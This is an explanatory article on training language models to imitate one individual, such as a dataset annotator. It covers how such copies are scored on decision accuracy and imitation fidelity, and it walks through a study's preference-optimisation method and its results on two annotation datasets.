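# Accuracy and imitation trade-offs when a model is trained to act like one person

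## What it means to copy one person, and how the copy is scored

Most language models learn from text by many people, and their output resembles no single author. Developers can also train a model to reproduce the behaviour of one individual, the *target person*. That behaviour might be the labels and comments of an annotator (someone who classifies examples for a dataset), the clicks of a shopper or the moves of a chess player. Researchers often call the resulting model a digital twin. The methods come from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from demonstrations rather than by trial and error. The usual aim of imitation learning is a model that does the task well. For example, *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) uses slow optimisation software as the "expert" to train a fast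 program intended to assign patients to physicians about as well. When a model is trained on a target person, the aim is to reproduce that person's behaviour, including habits and mistakes.

Researchers score these copies in several ways, and a copy that improves on one score does not always improve on the others. Training can make a copy easier to recognise as the target person while leaving its decisions no closer to that person's, or moving them further away.

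### One label and one reason

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators read 500 pairs of English sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair makes the second true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). They explained each label in one sentence. In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts printed in advance) might be as low as five or six cents apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Annotator 1 chose neutral because the first sentence mentions how low the price may be but not how high. Annotator 3 also chose neutral, and wrote that the first sentence gives no maximum cost. Annotator 2 chose contradiction because five or six cents is not $5. Annotator 4 chose entailment.

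If annotator 1 is the target person, a copy that answers "neutral" and explains that no maximum is given has made the right decision but explained it in annotator 3's words. Another copy might argue as annotator 1 did, contrasting how low the price may be with how high, but choose the wrong label, "contradiction". One item is weak evidence, since annotator 1 could easily have written annotator 3's sentence on another day. Over a hundred items, a habit of contrasting what the text says with what it leaves out would begin to show.

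### What there is to get right

*Decision accuracy* is the share of held-out cases (cases kept out of training) in which the model makes the same decision as the target person. *Outcome quality* is how good the model's decisions are by a standard independent of the person, such as whether a diagnosis is correct or a game is won. *Imitation fidelity* is how closely the model's behaviour over many cases matches the person's characteristic pattern, including their style and how often they give each kind of answer.

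The word "accuracy" causes confusion because papers use it for both decision accuracy and outcome quality. When Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) report label accuracy for their copies of annotators in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, they mean agreement with the annotator, so a copy that repeats the annotator's mistake is scored as correct. In the basic model of Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, an accurate label is one that agrees with the item's true label, so the same mistake is scored as wrong. "Fidelity" can be confusing too, because *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) uses it for decision accuracy, defining it as the tendency of a system to make the same decisions as its subject.

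Gawas and colleagues give the cleanest formal version of the difference. Write $x$ for the situation, $a^*$ for the expert's action and $\pi(x)$ for the model's. An imitation loss $\ell(\pi(x), a^*)$ measures how far the model's action lies from the expert's. Regret measures the difference in what the two actions cost, once the uncertain part of the world $\xi$ has turned out one way or another:

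$$C(x,\pi(x),\xi)-C(x,a^*,\xi)$$

If two physicians would serve a patient equally well, choosing the one the expert did not choose is an imitation error with zero regret. Gawas and colleagues treat regret as never negative, which holds if the expert's action is the best one available. People do not always take the best action, and a copy that avoids a person's blunder has negative regret but lower decision accuracy, because its choice differs from the person's.

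A copy can also match a person in one way but not in another. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) separates communicative fidelity (style, length, politeness) from decision fidelity, and *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) found that making twins talk like their owners did not make them judge like their owners.

### The scores

The simplest score counts how often the model makes the same decision as the person. When answers lie on a scale, researchers also use the mean absolute error, so that if the person answered 5, a 4 from the model counts as a smaller miss than a −5.

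Other scores compare the model's text with what the person wrote for the same item. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Embedding similarity turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Both scores rise when the texts share a subject, and any two people explaining the preprint item will mention prices and the context. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) checked such measures against human ratings of personalised text. One of them was Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. It correlated with ratings of factual content at 0.41 but with ratings of style at 0.06, so overlap is almost no evidence that a copy writes like a particular person.

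Frequency scores drop the item-by-item comparison. They ask whether the copy says "yes" as often as the person does, or writes sentences of the same length, or hedges at the same rate. A common yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ lies from another, $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If a person says yes 70% of the time and the copy 50%, the divergence from the person's distribution to the copy's is about 0.08. If the copy never says no, the divergence is infinite, because the person sometimes gives an answer to which the copy assigns zero probability. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives that same copy a divergence of only 0.36, so a paper that reports a KL figure has to state the direction.

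A model can get a good frequency score and still get every individual case wrong. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) illustrates this by randomly shuffling predictions of many people's answers to one question among those people. The distribution stays exactly the same, but all the information about individuals is lost. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* points out that a customer simulator can also look realistic on average when its errors about buyers cancel out its errors about non-buyers.

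*Recognisability*, one measure of imitation fidelity, is how reliably a classifier or judge attributes the model's output to the target person. Its value depends heavily on which features the classifier picks up. *Back in Style* (2026) compares texts by their short character sequences, which mostly reflect spelling, word endings and function words, so that the test does not presuppose the style features built into the paper's simulated users. The result also depends on the classifier's task, because it is easier for output to pass for a plausible speaker than to be identifiable as a particular one. In *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated speakers at civic meetings, fine-tuning roughly doubled the rate at which output fooled a classifier, from 0.325 to 0.639. Attribution to the right speaker also improved but often stayed lower.

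Chen and colleagues rescale recognisability into an imitation score, the *ImiScore*. A classifier reads batches of text and gives each batch a probability of coming from the target person. Let $m$ be the average probability for text the model writes as that person, $o$ the average for text the same method writes as other people, and $h$ the average for the person's own writing:

$$\text{ImiScore}=\frac{m-o}{h-o}$$

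Suppose the classifier gives the target person a probability of 0.20 on text made for others and 0.80 on the person's own text. A copy that reaches 0.65 then scores (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 0.75. A copy that reaches 0.86 scores 1.1. A score above 1 indicates *exaggeration*, which means that the output carries the person's distinguishing marks more strongly than the person's own behaviour does, so increases beyond 1 don't make the copy better.

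### How the training works

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training on recorded examples. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that training raises the probability of the token the demonstrator wrote next in each recorded response. After enough examples, the model's output takes on their format and phrasing. When the demonstrations are actions instead of sentences, the same procedure is called behavioural cloning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. This divergence is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something the person does, so SFT pushes the model to leave some probability on everything the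 person does.

Training a full model for each person would be expensive. A developer can instead keep the base model fixed and train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, for each person. The developer then switches between people by swapping adapters.

*Preference optimisation* trains on pairs of responses to the same input, one chosen and one rejected. A widely used form comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which showed how to train on such pairs without reinforcement learning. Before training starts, the developer freezes a copy of the model as a reference, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ is

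$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the model equals its reference, both ratios are 1, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket grows to log 4 and the loss falls. The constant $\beta$ governs how far the model may drift from the reference. With $\beta=1$, $\sigma$ reaches 0.9 once the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown ninefold. With $\beta=0.1$ it takes a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. (For responses of some thirty tokens that is roughly a doubling per token, so it is less extreme than it sounds.)

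The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both can fall, as long as the rejected one's falls further, and that the freed probability may go to responses that are not in the data.

In preference training, the chosen response is usually the better one. To copy a person, a developer can instead choose what that person wrote and reject what somebody else wrote about the same item, although both may be sensible. The *pair policy* is the rule for which two responses may form a pair. A strict policy requires both responses to make the same decision, so that they differ only in wording and reasoning. A policy's *looseness* is how much it lets the decisions differ.

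### Comparing copies on two scores at once

With two scores there is often no single best model. One model *dominates* another if it equals or beats it on every chosen metric and beats it on at least one. The models that no other tested model dominates form the *Pareto frontier*. Here are four invented copies of the same person:

| Model | Decision accuracy | ImiScore | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
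| A | 64% | 0.80 | on the frontier |
| B | 62% | 0.90 | on the frontier |
| C | 60% | 0.85 | B dominates it |
| D | 55% | 0.97 | on the frontier |

Someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to use C, but the scores alone don't determine which of A, B and D is best. Moving along the frontier from A to B loses two points of accuracy and gains 0.10 of ImiScore, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the copy is for. A new model with 64% accuracy and an ImiScore of 0.92 would dominate both A and B and push the frontier outward. A claim that a method "improves imitation" could refer to either change, but only pushing the frontier outward is an improvement for every user.

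The frontier also depends on the models tested and the metrics chosen. C might return to it if outcome quality were added as a third metric.

There may be a limit beyond the frontier of tested models that no model can pass. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that such a limit exists in image restoration, where an algorithm tries to recover a clean picture from a blurred or noisy one. They compared distortion, the average distance between the restored picture and the original, with perceptual quality, which depends on how closely the restored pictures as a collection follow the distribution of natural pictures. These two measures closely parallel matching decisions and matching frequencies. Near the limit, an algorithm can improve one only by making the other worse. Further away, both can improve together, so two scores that rose together while models were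 poor may start to move in opposite directions as the models get better.

### The simplest conflict

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions, and the model cannot tell apart the cases in one large group. The person says yes in 70% of those cases.

If a person says yes in 70% of decisions, a copy that always says yes matches 70% of them but never says no. A copy that says yes at random 70% of the time has the person's frequencies but matches only 58% of the decisions on average, 12 points fewer. Both say yes in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and both say no in 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

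If a person says yes 70% of the time, a copy that says yes with probability $q$ matches $0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$ of the decisions. As $q$ falls from 1 to 0.7, each point closer to the person's own rate lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. Below 0.7, both accuracy and the match to the person's rate get worse. So the frontier runs from $q=0.7$ to $q=1$, and a model can't get beyond it without more information about the cases. For a person who says yes at a rate $p$ above one half, matching the frequencies lowers accuracy by $(1-p)(2p-1)$ compared with always saying yes. This loss peaks at 12.5 points when $p$ is 75% and vanishes at 50% and 100%, so the 70% case is close to the worst.

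Blau and Michaeli describe the same mechanism for signals. If a noisy signal can be −1, 0 or +1, and 0 is rare enough, someone who always picks the most likely value will never pick 0. Drawing a value at random in proportion to its probability restores the right frequencies. They proved that the squared error of this method is at most twice the smallest achievable. The error rate in the yes-or-no case is also within a factor of two, at 42% for random draws and 30% for always picking the more likely answer.

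SFT's loss is lowest when the model gives yes a probability of 70%, so SFT alone does not force a copy to the always-yes end. The copy moves from 70/30 to 100/0 when it generates answers by taking the most probable token at every step, which is common practice. The same trained weights can therefore produce a copy at either end of the frontier, depending on how tokens are chosen, a setting that papers tend to leave in an appendix.

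Language models seem to lean towards the always-yes end. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models answering consumer surveys behaved much as if they were predicting one typical answer for each condition, and they lost most of the variety in human answers. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models received thirty rounds of one person's pricing decisions in an auction and had to produce the next thirty. The examples restored much of the variation, but even the best imitations varied less than people did. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) matched group frequencies much better by asking a model for a whole distribution than by asking it for one answer.

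A copy that drops a person's random errors does better than the person while being a poorer likeness. If yes is the correct answer in every one of these cases, the always-yes copy is right every time, while the person it copies is right 70% of the time. *What Broke & Why* states that a model trained to imitate can at best become as good as its demonstrator, but this example shows that the claim does not hold in general.

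### When the scores need not conflict

The results in that example depend on the model being unable to tell the cases apart. If one more relevant fact lets it separate the half in which the person always says yes from the half in which they say yes 40% of the time, choosing the likelier answer in each half matches 80% of decisions, up from 70%. Answering at the person's rate in each half matches 76%, up from 58%, and still reproduces the frequencies. Both ends of the frontier move outward. If the person is fully consistent, and the model has enough data and is capable of learning the pattern, the copy makes every decision as the person would and so also gets the frequencies right. Likewise, in Blau and Michaeli's theorem, no conflict arises when the degraded picture determines the original.

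Chew and colleagues divide the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, stable tendencies of the annotator, and situational noise from causes such as fatigue or distraction. A copy can learn the stable tendencies but not the noise, because nothing in the input predicts it. To the model, the noise is as random as the 70/30 coin. Weber-Genzel and colleagues showed their annotators all the explanations again, anonymously and at least a month later, and the annotators upheld 88.57% of their own. Annotators 2 and 4 both rejected what they had written about the newspaper preprints. The figure is an imperfect measure of consistency, since the annotators had by then read everyone else's reasons and some presumably changed their minds for good cause. It still suggests that even a very good copy can't reach perfect decision accuracy.

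Conflicts also arise for reasons other than the person's inconsistency, most commonly limited data. *Who are you?* (2026) built an impersonator from a decade of one person's messages on six platforms, and its section on future work describes people with little digital record as a much harder case. Limited data probably makes a person's decisions harder to copy than their style. A few hundred short explanations contain thousands of words in which habits of phrasing can recur, but only a few hundred decisions, with perhaps two or three on any particular kind of case.

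A training objective that rewards difference from other people can itself create a conflict between making the copy recognisable and making it accurate. Say the target person hedges in 60% of explanations and everyone else in 40%. A model trained on the contrast can keep lowering its loss by hedging in 90%, which makes it easier to recognise but less like the person. Image generation has a well-studied counterpart in guidance, a technique that pushes each picture towards what a classifier would associate with the requested description. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) measures the gain as the increase in that implicit classifier's log-probability, and the distortion as the KL divergence from the pictures the model would ordinarily produce for the same description. The two increase together. With loose training pairs, the other person's decision differs too, so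 the model can also lower its loss by shifting its decisions away from theirs, whether or not the target person would have decided that way on a new case.

Sometimes the conflict comes only from how the copy is scored. If annotator 1 has two habitual ways of saying that a text leaves something open, and the copy uses one where the annotator used the other, ROUGE-L falls even though the copy is just as much like the annotator.

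## Copying annotators' labels and explanations

Chen and colleagues trained copies of eight annotators, including the four who disagreed about newspaper preprints, and scored each copy on its labels, wording and recognisability. They released the study in May 2026 and presented it that October at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Their Munich laboratory, MaiNLP, hosts the code and the copies' outputs in a public repository called *CAPO*.

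### Eight annotators and their habits

Four of the eight annotators worked on VariErr, the dataset of sentence pairs. Weber-Genzel and colleagues recruited Master's students in computational linguistics, and the paper's first author joined them. Each person spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining the 500 items. The other four worked on a dataset of 500 pairs of Quora questions, which Chen and colleagues call R2. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe it in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, their account of a competition on predicting how people disagree. Each annotator gave every pair a score from −5 (definitely not paraphrases) to 5 (definitely paraphrases) and a short reason. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, calls these annotators experts, but their scores can differ widely. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen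 an alien?" they gave −1, −3, 5 and 4.

Chen and colleagues split each dataset into 300 items for training, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for testing. VariErr is missing some annotations, so each copy trained on it had between 251 and 282 training examples, compared with 300 for R2. Each test set has 400 human judgments, so one percentage point of accuracy equals four judgments.

The annotators differ in what they decide. About 52% of VariErr labels are neutral, 31% entailment and 17% contradiction. Two people picking labels at random in those proportions would agree 40% of the time. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is between 0.31 and 0.41 for the six pairs of annotators. By a rough calculation, each pair therefore agrees on 59% to 65% of labels. Chen and colleagues number the annotators in each group from 0 to 3. On R2, annotator 1 gives low scores in 59% of cases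 and annotator 2 gives high scores in 79%. The average gap between two R2 annotators ranges from 1.5 to 4.2 points.

The annotators also differ in how they write. On VariErr, annotator 2 often uses "could" and "maybe", while annotator 3 sometimes writes only "Irrelevant." On R2, one annotator sometimes writes only "The same topic." These habits are real but weak. Chew and colleagues found evidence of stable annotator tendencies when they fitted their model of labelling error to VariErr. Chen and colleagues measured twenty features of the explanations, such as length, quotation marks and words of uncertainty. On average, the annotator's identity accounts for only 3.9% of the variation in a feature on VariErr and 12.9% on R2. Randomly swapping the annotators' names within each item brings both figures below 1%, so the habits come from the annotators rather than the items.

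### Why one explanation is not enough

A classifier trained to identify who wrote a single VariErr explanation mostly detects its topic. Chen and colleagues embedded each text and trained classifiers to choose among the four annotators, using separate items for training and testing. The classifier was right 42.5% of the time when the embedding included the sentence pair, label and explanation, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 54.7% when the embedding included only the label and explanation.

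Even without the sentence pair, an explanation about preprints still resembles other explanations about preprints. To reduce this, Chen and colleagues embedded the input separately as a vector $u$ of length 1, embedded the label and explanation as a vector $v$ of length 1, and removed the part of $v$ that points along $u$:

$$v' = \frac{v-(v\cdot u)\,u}{\lVert v-(v\cdot u)\,u\rVert}$$

Suppose the input is (1, 0) and two annotators' responses are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The shared 0.8 comes from the topic. Removing it and rescaling leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which differ only by annotator. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and the removal is incomplete. To check how much of the input remained, Chen and colleagues tried to reconstruct its embedding from each version with a linear model. The model explained 50% of the embedding's variation when the input was part of the embedded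 text, 18% when it was not, and 4.5% after the removal. Subtracting $u$ from $v$ works much worse, with 32% explained, presumably because a response contains only part of $u$, so subtracting all of $u$ adds the rest with a minus sign.

Removing the input's direction brought accuracy on single explanations to 57.3%. Averaging several embeddings from one person raised accuracy much more, because the parts specific to each item point in different directions and partly cancel, while the person's repeated habits remain. If the item-specific parts were independent, averaging twenty of them would shrink them about 4.5-fold (the square root of 20). On VariErr, accuracy rose to 78.8% for groups of five, 92.3% for groups of twenty and 96.4% for groups of fifty. On R2, where the annotators are easier to tell apart, it was 87.8% for one response and 100% for groups of ten. The groups of fifty overlap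 heavily because Chen and colleagues drew 160 of them per person from only about 230 VariErr annotations, so the 96.4% rests on less independent evidence than the number of groups suggests.

### From prompts to paired training

Chen and colleagues made copies with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The simplest copies use only prompts, with no training. The baseline prompt contains the item and a bare name such as "Annotator_2", to show what the model does without information about the person. A second prompt adds fifty of the person's past annotations. A third instead adds a profile, a description of the person's habits that the same model wrote after reading fifty annotations. A fourth includes both the annotations and the profile.

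A description alone works badly, perhaps because it doesn't distinguish one annotator from another. All four VariErr profiles written by Qwen describe a strict annotator who chooses neutral when the text leaves something open. That may be true of each person, but past examples show how they differ. Leonardelli and colleagues report a similar contrast from the competition's overall winner, whose tests showed large gains from a person's earlier annotations and almost none from demographic facts.

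To train copies of the annotators, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate adapter for each annotator on only that person's labels and explanations. They also trained a shared adapter on all four annotators' data, with the annotator's name in the prompt.

Their new method, *cross-annotator preference optimisation* (CAPO), starts with a person's separate adapter and trains it further on pairs of responses to the same item, so that it prefers that person's response to another annotator's. The loss is the direct preference optimisation loss given earlier, with the fine-tuned adapter as the frozen reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and made one pass through the pairs. The main version on VariErr uses a strict pair policy, under which both responses must have the same label, and this gives 425 pairs per annotator. On R2, where two people rarely give exactly the same score,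 the scores may differ by one point. Under the VariErr rule, the two "neutral" explanations of the preprint item could form a pair. In training a copy of annotator 1, the remark about how low the price may be would be the chosen response and the remark about the missing maximum would be the rejected one. For annotator 3, the roles would be reversed. Because both responses have the same label, the pair would not directly teach the model which label to choose.

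Two settings affect the scores. All copies choose the most probable token at every step, so they lean towards each person's most common answer. Chen and colleagues chose among the saved versions of each CAPO copy with the same type of classifier that ImiScore uses, though they trained this one only on the annotators' training data.

### ImiScore with real numbers

The classifier behind ImiScore reads averaged groups of twenty responses. When it reads the VariErr annotators' own writing, it gives the true author an average probability of 0.951. Llama's separate adapters reach 0.909. The four probabilities always add up to 1, so the other three people share the remaining 0.091, or about 0.030 each, and that is also the average probability a person receives on text made for somebody else. The ImiScore formula then gives

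$$\frac{0.909-0.030}{0.951-0.030}\approx 0.95$$

Chen and colleagues report 0.946 because they compute the score for each annotator before averaging. A Llama copy that they trained without the same-label rule slightly exaggerates the annotators' writing. It reached a probability of 0.959, compared with 0.951 for the annotators' own writing, which gives a score of $(0.959-0.014)/(0.951-0.014)$, or 1.01.

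The ImiScore can make a poor copy look better than it is. On VariErr, Llama with a profile and fifty examples has an ImiScore of 0.432, but its average probability is only 0.260, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The averaging probably explains this. If the classifier attributes nearly every output to one annotator, that annotator's score has a denominator close to zero, so a trivial difference in the numerator becomes a large number. ImiScores in the middle of the range are therefore hard to interpret without the probabilities behind them.

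The other weakness is that the score may be too low for very good copies. Chen and colleagues trained the scoring classifier on the annotators' writing from all 500 items, including the test items, so its training data included the human texts that define a score of 1. Their classifier trained without the test data gives the human test groups 0.889 instead of 0.951, and gives Llama's CAPO copies 0.885. By the same calculation, those copies have an ImiScore of about 0.995 rather than the reported 0.964. Exaggeration may therefore begin somewhat below a reported score of 1.

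### The main results

The VariErr results below are averaged over the four annotators. Feature KL is the KL divergence from the person's distribution to the copy's, averaged over the twenty writing features, so lower is better. The judge is a large language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, that reads one output and picks the most similar of the four annotators' responses to that item. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

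| Model | Copy | Label accuracy | ROUGE-L | Feature KL | ImiScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | no history | 47.2% | 0.159 | 2.394 | −0.034 | 23.7% |
| | 50 examples | 53.5% | 0.186 | 0.692 | 0.179 | 26.5% |
| | profile | 49.2% | 0.131 | 4.391 | −0.348 | 24.0% |
| | profile and examples | 54.5% | 0.201 | 0.476 | 0.528 | 28.2% |
| | shared adapter | 63.2% | 0.244 | 0.280 | 0.308 | 26.3% |
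| | separate adapters | 63.8% | 0.283 | 0.084 | 0.859 | 30.0% |
| | CAPO | 62.7% | 0.281 | 0.081 | 0.888 | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no history | 31.5% | 0.153 | 2.036 | 0.023 | 26.5% |
| | 50 examples | 38.0% | 0.214 | 0.476 | 0.375 | 26.0% |
| | profile | 33.8% | 0.148 | 1.907 | 0.325 | 25.3% |
| | profile and examples | 41.2% | 0.210 | 0.539 | 0.432 | 27.5% |
| | shared adapter | 57.5% | 0.229 | 0.372 | 0.048 | 25.5% |
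| | separate adapters | 51.2% | 0.271 | 0.113 | 0.946 | 28.2% |
| | CAPO | 51.2% | 0.262 | 0.121 | 0.964 | 29.7% |

For R2, exact accuracy counts identical scores, and the average miss is the mean absolute error in points.

| Model | Copy | Exact accuracy | Average miss | ROUGE-L | Feature KL | ImiScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | no history | 29.2% | 2.45 | 0.071 | 5.188 | −0.004 | 23.7% |
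| | 50 examples | 40.7% | 1.70 | 0.197 | 0.587 | 0.810 | 46.3% |
| | profile | 27.8% | 2.48 | 0.100 | 2.740 | 0.651 | 36.0% |
| | profile and examples | 41.5% | 1.67 | 0.276 | 0.246 | 0.956 | 51.0% |
| | shared adapter | 44.3% | 1.62 | 0.304 | 0.220 | 0.806 | 45.5% |
| | separate adapters | 45.0% | 1.48 | 0.307 | 0.130 | 0.936 | 51.2% |
| | CAPO | 45.5% | 1.49 | 0.316 | 0.112 | 0.973 | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no history | 20.7% | 3.19 | 0.068 | 1.515 | 0.015 | 23.0% |
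| | 50 examples | 27.3% | 3.33 | 0.213 | 0.480 | 0.879 | 36.7% |
| | profile | 18.0% | 4.19 | 0.098 | 0.913 | 0.175 | 26.0% |
| | profile and examples | 27.3% | 3.39 | 0.230 | 0.257 | 0.865 | 37.0% |
| | shared adapter | 38.5% | 2.05 | 0.209 | 0.683 | 0.191 | 26.5% |
| | separate adapters | 45.0% | 1.54 | 0.290 | 0.118 | 0.972 | 51.2% |
| | CAPO | 46.0% | 1.47 | 0.293 | 0.187 | 0.995 | 53.0% |

Training a separate adapter made by far the largest difference. Compared with the best prompt for the same model, it improved decision accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset, and ImiScore in three. CAPO added much less, raising ImiScore by 0.02 to 0.04 and the judge's accuracy by 1.5 to 4.8 points. It hardly changed decision accuracy, roughly as expected when it trains on pairs whose decisions agree or nearly agree. Compared with the separate adapters, CAPO got four fewer judgments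 right out of 400 with Qwen on VariErr, the same number with Llama, and two and four more on R2. The ImiScore gains are more robust to resampling of the test items on R2 than on VariErr.

One published example shows the kind of change CAPO makes. The first sentence is "I guess history repeats itself, Jane." The second says that the speaker truly thinks a prior situation shows history repeating itself. The annotator objected that the context doesn't specify what shows this. The copy trained only by fine-tuning wrote that both sentences suggest history repeats itself. The CAPO copy wrote that the context doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks, which reproduces the annotator's habit of pointing out what the text leaves out but identifies a different omission.

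Feature KL and ImiScore are both meant to capture a person's pattern, but one can also improve while the other worsens. With Llama on R2, CAPO raised ImiScore from 0.972 to 0.995, while Feature KL grew by 59%, from 0.118 to 0.187. The copy became easier to attribute to the person, but the frequency of its habits matched the person's less closely. Chen and colleagues trace part of this to modal words such as "might" and "should", and they note that CAPO can also overcorrect length. With Qwen on the same data, CAPO brought most of the features they list closer to the person, especially explanation length, whose divergence fell from 0.169 to 0.026. CAPO therefore doesn't always exaggerate a person's habits, but it can do so even when ImiScore rises.

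### Right labels in nobody's voice

Llama's adapters on VariErr show the widest gap between label accuracy and recognisability. The shared adapter matched 57.5% of the labels with an ImiScore of 0.048, while the separate adapters matched 51.2% with an ImiScore of 0.946. The shared adapter got 25 more of the 400 decisions right, but its copies of the annotators were almost impossible to tell apart.

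Chen and colleagues suggest that the shared adapter learns an average of the four annotators and makes little use of the name in the prompt. This would explain both numbers. The shared adapter trained on 1,055 examples of the task, about four times as many as each separate adapter, and most of what helps it choose a label is the same for all four people. Averaging has little effect on labels, because people mostly agree on them, but it removes a style that only one person has.

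Llama's separate adapters, its most recognisable copies of these annotators, matched 51.2% of their labels. Always answering "neutral" would do about as well, matching about 52%. Picking labels at random in the annotators' overall proportions would match about 40%, so the copies may still have learned something about individual items, depending on how often they answer "neutral".

This conflict between shared and separate training does not always occur. With Qwen on VariErr, the two kinds of adapter had nearly equal label accuracy (63.2% and 63.8%), and on R2 the separate adapters were better on both scores with both models. The R2 annotators use the scale so differently that an averaged score suits few of them. But the competition's best entry on R2 shows that a shared model can distinguish between annotators when it receives more than a name. It used a single small language model for all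 four annotators and missed their scores by 8% of the scale, or 0.8 points. It also took annotators' explanations as input, so its result isn't comparable with that of a model that has to write its own explanations.

Larger models showed a similar gap without any training. Chen and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B with profiles and fifty examples. On VariErr, Qwen3-235B had the highest label accuracy in the study, 65.5%, but an ImiScore of only 0.566. Llama-3.1-70B was less accurate (61.0%) but imitated better (0.687). On R2, Qwen3-235B almost closed the gap, with an ImiScore of 0.981 and the smallest average error of any copy (1.42 points), though its exact accuracy of 43.0% was lower than that of the 4B CAPO copy.

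A capable model can do well on VariErr labels without knowing much about the person, because the annotators agree with each other in roughly 59% to 65% of cases. The best copies match their target 63% to 66% of the time, about as often as a fellow annotator would. Qwen3-235B with a prompt looks like the best copy on label accuracy alone. When ImiScore is also considered, it is one end of a Pareto frontier that runs through Qwen3-4B's separate adapters and CAPO copies to Llama's CAPO copies, which have 51.2% label accuracy and an ImiScore of 0.964. Both shared adapters fall behind the frontier.

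When Llama-3.2-3B was given fifty examples in the prompt on R2, its ImiScore rose from 0.015 to 0.879, but its average error also grew, from 3.19 to 3.33 points. The model picked up the annotators' phrasing from the examples but not their judgment of how similar two questions are.

### Is it only surface style?

A classifier could become highly confident by detecting trivial markers, such as one annotator's "Q1 asks" or another's three-word explanations. A copy would then earn a high ImiScore by repeating the marker, whatever its reasoning. To test this, Chen and colleagues used *residualisation*, in which they fitted a linear model to predict an explanation's embedding from its countable features, subtracted the prediction, and classified what remained. For the annotators' own writing, accuracy on groups of twenty stayed at 98% on VariErr and 100% on R2, even after they subtracted the prediction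 based on all the features.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the annotators differ only in such markers. It is weaker evidence about the copies, because accuracy so close to 100% cannot show a partial loss of information, and a linear model cannot remove a marker that the embedding encodes in a more complicated way. When Chen and colleagues applied the strictest removal to the copies, CAPO lost some of its advantage over plain fine-tuning, particularly on R2. At least part of what CAPO adds is therefore surface style, so they treat the classifier as a measure of labels, framing and writing habits together.

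ImiScore and label accuracy are not fully separate scores, because each embedded response includes the annotator's label. An annotator who chooses "neutral" unusually often is recognisable partly for that reason. The classifier also chooses among only four annotators, so a copy of annotator 2 has to resemble annotator 2 more than it resembles three other people. This is much easier than being recognisable as annotator 2 among thousands.

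The language-model judge provides a partial check, because Chen and colleagues did not use it in training or in choosing versions. CAPO does better in all four of the judge's comparisons, but on VariErr the judge identifies the target from CAPO copies only 30% to 33% of the time, not far above guessing. That fits the earlier finding that a single explanation contains little information about who wrote it. Chen and colleagues also repeated the test on a selection of outputs with the four human responses in different orders, and CAPO equalled or beat fine-tuning in 14 of 16 comparisons.

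### What human raters saw

Two people rated explanations from copies of the four annotators on 50 VariErr items. They judged whether each explanation made sense as that annotator's, meaning that it was coherent, grounded in the sentences, compatible with what the annotator had actually written, and similar in style. An explanation could pass even if its label was wrong. Each rater made 200 of these judgments for each kind of copy.

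| Rater | CAPO | Fine-tuning only | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 43.5% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 45.5% | 45.0% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that both raters produced the same ranking, with CAPO first and prompting last. But the second rater accepted 92, 91 and 90 explanations out of 200, so changing their mind about two of them could have reversed the ranking. The first rater accepted four more CAPO explanations than fine-tuned ones. The raters disagreed on 33 of the 200 CAPO explanations. The shared ranking is therefore little evidence of how large CAPO's advantage is, or even of whether human readers would notice one.

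The raters differed most over prompting. The first found it much worse than training, while the second found the two about equal, although prompting scores much lower on ImiScore. Each rater accepted less than half of the explanations from every kind of copy. The published acceptance rates don't include the annotators' own explanations, so it is unclear how far 46% falls below the rate a real annotator would get.

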